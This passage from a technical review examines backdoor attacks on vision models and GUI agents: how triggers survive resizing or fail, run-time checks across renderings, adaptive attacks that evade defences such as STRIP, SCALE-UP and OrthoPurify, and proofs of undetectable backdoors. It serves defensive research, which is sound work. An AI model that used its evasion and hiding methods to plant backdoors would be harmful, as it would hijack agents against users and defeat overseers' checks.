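| Patch, varied in training | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Faint patch | 100.0% | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| Faint patch, varied in training | 99.9% | 99.9% | 98.7% |
| Clean-label attack | 95.6% | 95.7% | 3.7% |
| Clean-label attack, varied in training | 86.0% | 86.3% | 90.9% |

Mirroring worked well against two of the three ordinary attacks, but it did nothing against the clean-label attack because that attack's trigger was symmetrical. Mirroring lowered clean accuracy by less than a point, compared with three to four points for ShrinkPad. Training on varied triggers made both defences almost useless.

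Li, Zhai and colleagues also printed some triggered images and photographed them from different distances. In all the examples they show, the strengthened backdoor worked and the ordinary one failed. When they tested the strengthened attacks against the defences, they transformed the clean training images too, because the black border that ShrinkPad adds could otherwise have become a trigger. *BATT* later deliberately used image transformations as triggers.

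Some attacks on agents already include similar variation, as Ye and colleagues' did with its randomly placed patch. In VIBMA, Wang and colleagues' attack on phone agents, the attacker uses random crops, flips and shifts when computing the poisoned pixels so that the pixels still work when the layout moves.

### Backdoored agents at other sizes and resolutions

Four studies tested backdoored agents on screenshots that differed from those used in training or in the main test. The changes in the table were tested in separate experiments, so the rows do not rank the attacks.

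| Trigger | Original condition | Attack success | Changed condition | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notification icon | 1080 × 2400 | 95.87% | 1440 × 3120 | 93.73% |
| Notification icon | 1080 × 2400 | 95.87% | 720 × 1280 | 89.40% |
| Notification icon | 1080 × 2400 | 95.87% | 1344 × 2992 | 87.27% |
| Noise patch, 2B model | Web screens | 82.2% | Desktop screens | 39.0% |
| Noise patch, 7B model | Web screens | 87.5% | Desktop screens | 41.6% |
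| Moving mark | Unaltered | 87.37% | Resized | 82.15% |
| Moving mark | Unaltered | 87.37% | JPEG compression | 83.49% |
| Moving mark | Unaltered | 87.37% | Cropped | 73.08% |
| Full-screen noise | Resized as in training | 98.9% | Not resized | 0.0% |

Luo and colleagues poisoned screenshots at only one resolution, with the notification always in the same position, but their backdoor kept most of its strength at three other resolutions. The 95.87% comes from their main test of the same agent. The success rate doesn't depend on screen shape in any obvious way, since it was lowest on the 1344 × 2992 screens, which have almost the same proportions as the training screens. A tester with several phones would therefore probably still see this backdoor activate if the right notification appeared, but a user could not avoid it by changing phones.

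Ye and colleagues resized their test screenshots and found that the attack stayed strong at scale factors from 0.5 to 2 but weakened more at much larger sizes. They explain that a vision-language model usually shrinks an image that exceeds its pixel limit, which also changes the trigger. For example, shrinking a screenshot from 3,840 to 1,280 pixels wide would reduce a 20-pixel-wide patch to about 7 pixels.

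Shrinking would fit their suspicion that high resolution weakened the attack on desktop screens when GPT-4o did the planning. The same attack succeeded on about 97% of desktop screens in their separate grounding test, so desktop layouts alone don't seem to be the cause. But the two tests also used different screens and instructions, so resolution may not explain the whole difference. Even the lower rates were more than seven times those of clean models, which chose the patch's position on 5.3% and 5.5% of desktop screens.

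VIBMA's moving mark also survived most changes. Cropping the screenshot lowered attack success by about 14 percentage points, probably because it sometimes cut off part of the trigger. It also lowered the rate of correct steps on clean screens from 93.88% to 85.52%. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time for every combination of three trigger types and six apps, including WhatsApp, Google Maps and Amazon. The apps' layouts differ a good deal, but Wang and colleagues did not change any one app's layout while keeping everything else the same.

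The full-screen noise trigger gives the strongest evidence that changing the image can disable a backdoor. Kou and colleagues discovered this effect by accident. They had trained the agent on screenshots limited to about 1 million pixels, which would shrink a 1,080 by 2,400 pixel screen to about 62% of its width and height. When they first collected data for testing IDEA, they left out this resizing, and the agent took the attacker's action on none of 1,000 triggered steps. After they restored the resizing, the agent took that action on 989.

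Running the agent without resizing stopped the backdoor but also made the agent much less useful. It took the correct action on 60.1% of clean steps, compared with 89.6% in an earlier evaluation with resizing. The trigger still had some effect inside the model. Without resizing, 12.9% of triggered steps were unusual enough to pass IDEA's first check, compared with 4.3% of clean steps.

This accident also shows that a test before deployment can miss a backdoor. A tester whose software didn't resize screenshots could put the trigger on every screen and see no attack, while users whose software did resize them would be attacked almost every time. Testers should therefore process screenshots exactly as the deployed agent will, and also test other sizes.

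### Comparing actions on several renderings

A defender could also use interface variation as a run-time check, by asking the agent what it would do on several versions of the current screen:

1. The software renders the screen in several ways, such as a light theme, a dark theme and 80% zoom, without changing the task.
2. The agent proposes an action for each rendering but does not carry it out.
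3. The software converts each click into the button or other element it would hit, because the same button has different coordinates in each rendering.
4. If the actions match, the agent proceeds. If they differ, the software asks a person or chooses the most common action.

A simple measure of agreement is

A = (number of renderings that give the most common action) / (number of renderings)

If the agent chooses "Search" in four of five renderings and "Accept All" in the other, A is 0.8. This check flags disagreement, whereas STRIP and SCALE-UP flag unusually stable predictions. The check can catch a backdoor only if at least one rendering stops the trigger from working.

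Asking a person gives very different results from taking a vote. Suppose there are five renderings, the trigger works or fails independently on each, and the agent acts correctly whenever the trigger fails.

| Chance that the trigger works on each rendering | All five give the attacker's action | A majority gives the attacker's action |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 99% |
| 39% | 1% | 30% |

If the trigger works 90% of the time in each rendering, independently of the others, voting would almost always let the attack through. Requiring all five actions to match would stop 41% of the attacks. Real renderings would probably be less independent, so the check would catch fewer attacks. A trigger in a product photo looks the same in light and dark themes, so the agent could make the same wrong choice in both. Zooming changes the photo, but the noise patch survived moderate scaling.

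Requiring agreement would also interrupt many clean tasks. In the *GUI-Perturbed* tests, restyling changed whether the agent hit its target in 15% of clean steps. If a second rendering had the same effect, the software would flag at least those steps. If errors were independent between steps, it would interrupt about 91% of clean fifteen-step tasks. Restyling in those tests included shuffling the buttons, so a milder change might cause fewer alarms, and a more capable agent might be more consistent.

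With only a few renderings, the defender may also have trouble setting a threshold. Five renderings allow only five values of A, from 0.2 to 1. If 4% of clean steps score 0.6 or less and 12% score 0.8 or less, no threshold gives a false-positive rate between 4% and 12%. Kou and colleagues had a similar problem adapting SCALE-UP to phone agents. Its agreement score also has few possible values, and so many clean steps reached the highest value that the detector never raised an alarm when the target false-positive rate was 1%.

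Their test of TeCo on corrupted screenshots is the closest experiment to a comparison across renderings. TeCo caught almost no hijacked steps, although its AUROC was 0.882 for the full-screen icon overlay. For the patch, its AUROC was 0.486, no better than guessing. This is only weak evidence against comparing renderings, because corrupting a screenshot is different from changing its theme, and TeCo measures uneven robustness to different corruptions rather than disagreement between actions.

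Each extra rendering also takes time. Five runs at 0.65 seconds each would take 3.25 seconds per step, plus the time to redraw the screen. Some apps have no dark theme, and reloading a page in another layout could erase a half-completed form. Scaling the screenshot avoids these problems, but a trigger that survives scaling would still activate the backdoor.

### Themes and layouts remain untested

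No published experiment appears to have changed a screen's theme or layout with a trigger present and measured whether a backdoored GUI agent still responds to the trigger. Existing tests cover resolution, scaling, image corruption and differences between apps or platforms. One likely reason is that researchers mostly test these attacks on recorded screenshots, which they can easily resize but can't switch to a dark theme or give a new button layout without rebuilding the screen.

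Working apps such as those in *OpenApps* would make the experiment possible. Researchers could run a clean agent and a backdoored version of it on eight versions of an interface, each with and without the trigger. Running 200 steps for each of the 32 combinations, or 6,400 steps in total, would take about 70 minutes at 0.65 seconds per step. 200 steps per combination would usually be enough to detect a fall in attack success from 90% to 80% between two versions. The clean agent's results would show how many of the failures were ordinary mistakes.

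## What adaptive attacks show about the defences

Researchers designed most of the attacks in the preceding experiments without a particular defence in mind. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and tries to defeat it. Since researchers usually publish their defences, often with code, defenders should expect serious attackers to know them. How attackers can use that knowledge depends on what they control.

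| The attacker controls | They can change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The training data | Images and sometimes labels | Adaptive-Blend leaves correct labels on some triggered images |
| The training | Also the loss and the random numbers | A loss term taught a model to pass SCALE-UP's brightness test |
| The released weights | Any weight, even after training | An attacker creates a backdoor by choosing how to round the weights |

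A company that trains its own model on outside data mainly has to worry about poisoned examples, while someone who downloads a finished model has to worry about every threat in the table. A defence that works against one attacker may not work against another, and TED-LaST has been tested almost only against attackers who poison data. An attacker may also know how a defence works without knowing every setting, such as which layers IBD-PSC will scale in a particular model.

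### What a fair test needs

A fair test of a defence includes an adaptive attack designed to target the assumption the defence relies on. OrthoPurify stopped every ordinary attack in its main test but, at its default setting, failed against a backdoor trained to keep its weight changes within the usual directions. Testing more ordinary attacks would probably not have revealed this weakness. The adaptive attack must also work on an undefended model, since otherwise its failure against the defence is not evidence that the defence works.

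Testers should report clean accuracy beside attack success, because neither an attack nor a defence is worth much if it severely reduces the model's accuracy. In one test of the detector TeCo, the attacker evaded detection but nearly halved the model's accuracy. Abad and colleagues found that about 65% of defences at AI conferences and 80% at security conferences are reported with attack success rates, but only 48% and 39%, respectively, with clean accuracy.

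Results on models without a backdoor matter because most downloaded models probably have none. Suppose 10 of 1,000 models have a backdoor, and a scan catches nine of them but wrongly flags 12% of the clean ones. It would flag about 119 clean models, so only about 7% of its alarms would be correct.

Test images should resemble those the model will see in use, and testers should repeat each experiment. When Abad and colleagues ran one experiment ten times, clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but attack success varied widely for more than half of them. They also recommend including simple attacks, because a defence built for harder ones can miss them. Testers should also train a repaired model further, since a backdoor that seems to be gone can return.

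### How researchers have tested their defences

The review by Abad and colleagues covers 183 papers published between 2018 and 2025. All come from nine leading AI and security conferences except STRIP and Fine-Pruning, which the reviewers added because so many other papers use them for comparison.

About 58% of the defences consider an adaptive attacker (55% at AI conferences and 67% at security conferences). Yet Abad and colleagues write in their introduction that researchers almost never test against such attackers. The discrepancy may be because "considering" an adaptive attacker can mean anything from a paragraph of discussion to a full experiment.

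They also report that 73% of the defences were evaluated only on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, although elsewhere they state this without the word "only". About 20% of the papers use ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Only nine papers measure how well the attack is hidden, and about 5% report how long the defence takes to run.

### Results by dataset

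Abad and colleagues then tested 15 defences (their abstract gives 16) on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, using four kinds of network. They used five attacks: a patch, an overlay, WaNet (which warps the image), AdvDoor (which uses an adversarial perturbation as its trigger) and Narcissus (a clean-label attack). They poisoned between 0.5% and 20% of the training data, and also ran the defences on clean data. They count 2,798 successful runs (their abstract gives the total as over 3,000), which took more than 170 days of computing.

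None of these attacks targets a particular defence. The benchmark therefore shows how well defences work on new datasets and networks, but provides little evidence about adaptive attackers.

Proactive Defensive Backdoor (PDB) plants a harmless backdoor to override the attacker's. On MNIST, it kept clean accuracy at about 99% and attack success below 10%. Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) repairs a model using a fine-tuned copy. It did best overall on CIFAR-100, where its clean accuracy on the three convolutional networks was roughly 65% to 75% and attack success was about 25%.

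Only MetaSift, a 2023 method, combined low attack success with high clean accuracy on ImageNet-1K. It looks for a clean subset of the training data before the main training starts. Across the four networks, it kept attack success to at most 1% and clean accuracy between 66% and 80%. The other defences either left attack success high or reduced clean accuracy to almost nothing, and some ran out of time or memory. NAD severely damaged the models, and PDB failed completely.

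MetaSift did badly on CIFAR-100, however. The table gives averages over attacks and networks on that dataset.

| Defence | Clean accuracy, no poison | Clean accuracy, 1% poison | Attack success, 1% poison | Attack success, 20% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaSift | 12.6% | 12.3% | 22.7% | 68.3% |
| NAD | 68.3% | 64.5% | 33.2% | 25.0% |
| PDB | 71.6% | 64.8% | 36.7% | 20.7% |
| Spectral signatures | 69.1% | 57.9% | 63.5% | 95.3% |
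| SCALE-UP | 62.4% | 63.2% | 62.4% | 84.3% |

With MetaSift, the models classified only about one picture in eight correctly, even when the data was not poisoned. Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings, which they acknowledge probably made several defences look worse than they are. Tuning MetaSift for CIFAR-100 might give a much better result.

NAD and PDB probably appear to do better when more of the data is poisoned only because the averages at 20% leave out the Narcissus attack. Narcissus alters only images of the target class, and each class makes up 1% of CIFAR-100, so it cannot poison 20% of the data. Against simpler triggers on CIFAR-100, NAD and PDB reduced attack success to 1% or less. The most usable result against Narcissus came from Trap and Replace, a 2022 method, with about 22% attack success and 53% clean accuracy.

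Abad and colleagues also calculated how much each defence's attack success rate varied between datasets:

score = average over experiments of (1/3) · Σ |rate on dataset i − mean rate|

If the rates were 5%, 20% and 95%, the mean would be 40% and the score would be (35 + 20 + 55)/3, or about 37 points. Trap and Replace, PDB and a repair method called I-BAU had scores near zero, which suggests high consistency, but on ImageNet-1K, Trap and Replace and I-BAU reduced clean accuracy to almost nothing and PDB did not work.

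### Hiding in pixels, representations and weights

Some defences inspect the image, others the model's internal representations, and others the weights. Abad and colleagues point out that an attack can be well hidden in one of these places and obvious in another. They recommend testing defences against attacks that hide in different places rather than adding more attacks of the same type.

| Attack | Hidden in pixels | Hidden in representations | Hidden in weights |
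|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | Yes | No | No |
| Adaptive-Blend | No | Yes | No |
| Grond | Yes | Yes | Yes |

*Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* found that attacks designed to hide in pixels or representations still produced neurons that were conspicuously involved in the backdoor. Pruning defences can find and remove such neurons. The paper introduces Grond, an attack that uses a faint adversarial perturbation as its trigger and adjusts the model's weights during training to make the backdoor harder to find in them. The same adjustment made most of the common older attacks substantially more resistant to defences that work on the weights.

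Grond's attacker has to control the training, so a developer who trains their own model is less exposed than someone who downloads one.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A better test might find Grond even if it gets past today's tests. But Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, if certain mathematical problems are hard, some backdoors would escape every efficient test, meaning any test whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem.

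Their first construction uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The attacker adds a signature checker to an ordinary classifier. The checker treats part of each input as a possible signature of the rest, and overrides the classifier's answer if the signature is valid. In the paper's example, a dishonest supplier builds a loan classifier for a bank, then sells customers small changes to their applications that guarantee approval.

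A tester who can only query the model would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which it differs from the original. Someone with the weights could not find such an input either, although they might notice the signature checker. Seeing triggered examples would not help, because each input needs its own signature. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also prove that an attacker can protect any network against gradient-descent fine-tuning. The protected network has one more layer and gives the same outputs, but gradient descent leaves its weights unchanged.

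They also describe backdoors that remain hidden from someone who has the weights and the training data, but these are for much simpler models. The main example is a network with one hidden layer:

h(x) = sign(Σᵢ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)))

Training sets the weights wᵢ, while gᵢ and bᵢ are random and stay fixed. The attacker chooses the gᵢ so that they look random but contain a secret key k. Adding k to any input changes each gᵢ · x by about one half plus a whole number. Since cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt), every term changes sign, and so does the model's answer. The attacker can run the rest of the training honestly on the client's data.

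This backdoor is easy to copy once someone has seen it work, because subtracting a clean input from its triggered version reveals k. A client could prevent the backdoor by supplying the random numbers and requiring a proof that the supplier followed the agreed training procedure. But producing the proof takes much more work than the training itself, and the proof does not help a client who needs the supplier to design the procedure.

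### Whether the cryptographic findings of 2026 matter

Each construction rests on a different assumption. The last column of the table takes account of the discoveries about cryptography in late 2026.

| Backdoor | Hidden from | Assumption | Effect of the 2026 findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature checker in any classifier | Someone who can only query the model | One-way functions exist: they are easy to compute but hard to reverse | None on the theorem; some signature schemes may be weaker |
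| One-layer cosine network | Someone with the weights and data | Certain problems on arbitrary lattices are hard | None on the theorem |
| One-layer ReLU network | Someone with the weights and data | It is hard to find a planted clique, a hidden group of fully connected points in a random network | These findings do not concern it |

Detecting the backdoor in the cosine network would require solving the Continuous Learning With Errors problem. This is as hard as finding approximately shortest vectors in arbitrary lattices, which are regular grids of points, in this case in many dimensions.

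In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for problems on structured lattices. According to Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, the algorithm exploits the special algebraic properties that make cryptography on these lattices more efficient. Arbitrary lattices need not have these properties. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, says that Anthropic reported no faster attack on unstructured lattices and that some of its other results strengthen the theoretical case for their security. CIRG also mentions slightly faster classical attacks that followed OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but those concern structured lattices too.

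A result from September comes closer to the assumption behind the cosine network. Hu (2026), in *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples*, gives an algorithm for some unstructured versions of Learning With Errors, a closely related problem. Its running time is

2^Θ(n / ln ln n)

where n is the dimension and Θ allows for a constant factor. The divisor ln ln n grows very slowly, from about 1.9 when n is 1,000 to 2.6 when n is a million. The algorithm is therefore still far slower than polynomial, and the theorem on undetectable backdoors rules out only polynomial-time tests.

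On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced, without disclosing details, that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect the US post-quantum standards. If the weaknesses affect a particular signature scheme, an attacker could build the backdoor on a different scheme.

### What poisoned labels cannot hide

An attacker can plant these backdoors only by editing the model or controlling the random numbers used in training. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who works only through the labels of poisoned data cannot get the same protection. The model has to learn from examples which inputs contain the trigger, so a defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and learn the same rule.

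If the backdoor fails on a fraction ε₁ of triggered inputs and fires on a fraction ε₀ of clean ones, the rule the defender recovers this way is wrong on at most a fraction max(ε₀, ε₁) of all inputs. An attacker who makes the rule too hard for the defender to learn also makes it too hard for the model to learn.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. In one version, the trigger was a value of at least 512 in a secret position. The backdoored models told triggered lists from clean ones with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. In the other version, the trigger depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, and both sets of models stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing.

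The proof assumes that the defender has the weights and enough labelled examples of the trigger, which the buyer of a GUI agent is unlikely to have. It also excludes attackers who tailor the poisoned inputs to a secret key. It therefore seems not to cover clean-label attacks such as VIBMA, which change the pixels but not the labels.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you cannot see. They build on an old method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose that a program P adds two numbers, wrapping round at some maximum, but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u and computes

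P(P(x, u), P(y, −u))

If all three additions are correct, the result is (x + u) + (y − u) = x + y. The chance that at least one is wrong is at most 3 × 15% = 45%. Repeating the calculation with new values of u and taking the majority answer therefore makes an error very unlikely, without the user having to find out which inputs cause the errors.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues apply the same idea to a model that predicts a number, when the true answer is close to a linear function of the input. The defender estimates the answer for a suspicious input by querying the model at two random points on a line through that input and extrapolating back from the two predictions. If the model predicts 14 at distance 2 from the input and 18 at distance 4, the estimate for the input itself is 10, whatever the backdoor would have produced there. The defender repeats this with other points and takes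 the median of the estimates.

This differs from adding noise to an input and averaging the model's answers, a defence that Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues analysed in 2022. Averaging works only if the noise is much larger than the change made by the trigger. An attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger or corrupt the model's answers to all inputs near the target. Such an attacker gains little against the newer method, because each point the method queries is, on its own, a random ordinary input.

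The guarantee requires the suspect model to be accurate on average, which the defender can check with labelled examples. It also requires the inputs to follow a known distribution and the correct answers to be close to a linear function, a polynomial or a "Fourier-heavy" function. Fourier-heavy functions include shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few inputs. The defender usually has to assume that the correct answers have one of these forms.

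The basic linear method can also require a very accurate model. To keep the final error below δ, it needs a model whose error is usually below δ/(20n), where n is the number of values in the input. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so the model's usual error would have to be less than 1/61,440 of the error the user will accept. An improved version can use a less accurate model if the noise in the true labels is not malicious.

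### What the proofs leave open for vision models

The backdoors proven to be hidden from someone who has the weights are in networks with one hidden layer and fixed random features. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues call this construction a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive further training. Modern vision models have many layers, and developers usually train all or most of them. The signature backdoor can be added to any classifier, but it is unclear how well an attacker could disguise the signature checker from someone who inspects the weights.

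The removal method has a similar gap, because nobody has shown that the correct label for a photograph, or the correct click on a screenshot, is close to one of the functions of the pixels that the method requires. Such closeness seems unlikely for ordinary pictures, since moving a cat slightly can change thousands of pixel values without changing the label.

The undetectability theorems also do not rule out limiting the harm a backdoor can do. For example, a user can require confirmation before an agent sends money, even if no test could have revealed the backdoor.

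### Whether a beatable defence is still useful

Many attackers will not know a defence fully or control the training. A defence that fails against an attacker with those advantages may still stop the others, or make their attacks harder. Some of the experiments support this. The attack that evaded SCALE-UP left a backdoor that a little random noise could largely disable. Evading OrthoPurify required control of the training, so someone who can only slip examples into a public dataset could not use that attack.

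But adapting to a defence can also take little work. Mo and colleagues defeated STRIP just by adding correctly labelled triggered images to the training data. Once someone has published the code for an adaptive attack, other attackers can use it without repeating the research.

The value of a beatable defence therefore depends on how often attackers adapt to it. Suppose a defence stops 95% of ordinary attacks and 10% of adaptive ones. It stops 78% of all attacks if one in five is adaptive, but only 27% if four in five are. The experiments don't measure how common adaptive attacks are in practice, and attackers are likely to adapt more often as a defence becomes popular.

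Combining defences that rest on different assumptions should make adaptation harder, because one attack then has to satisfy several conditions at once. Grond suggests that an attacker who controls the training can do this. Each added defence may also reduce clean accuracy or cause more false alarms, so even a useful combination may leave people whose models have no backdoor worse off.

A defence that takes little compute and does little harm to clean models can be worth using even if some attackers can beat it, provided it does not replace other precautions. If a developer lets an agent make payments unsupervised because a scan found nothing, a missed backdoor could do more damage than it could have before.
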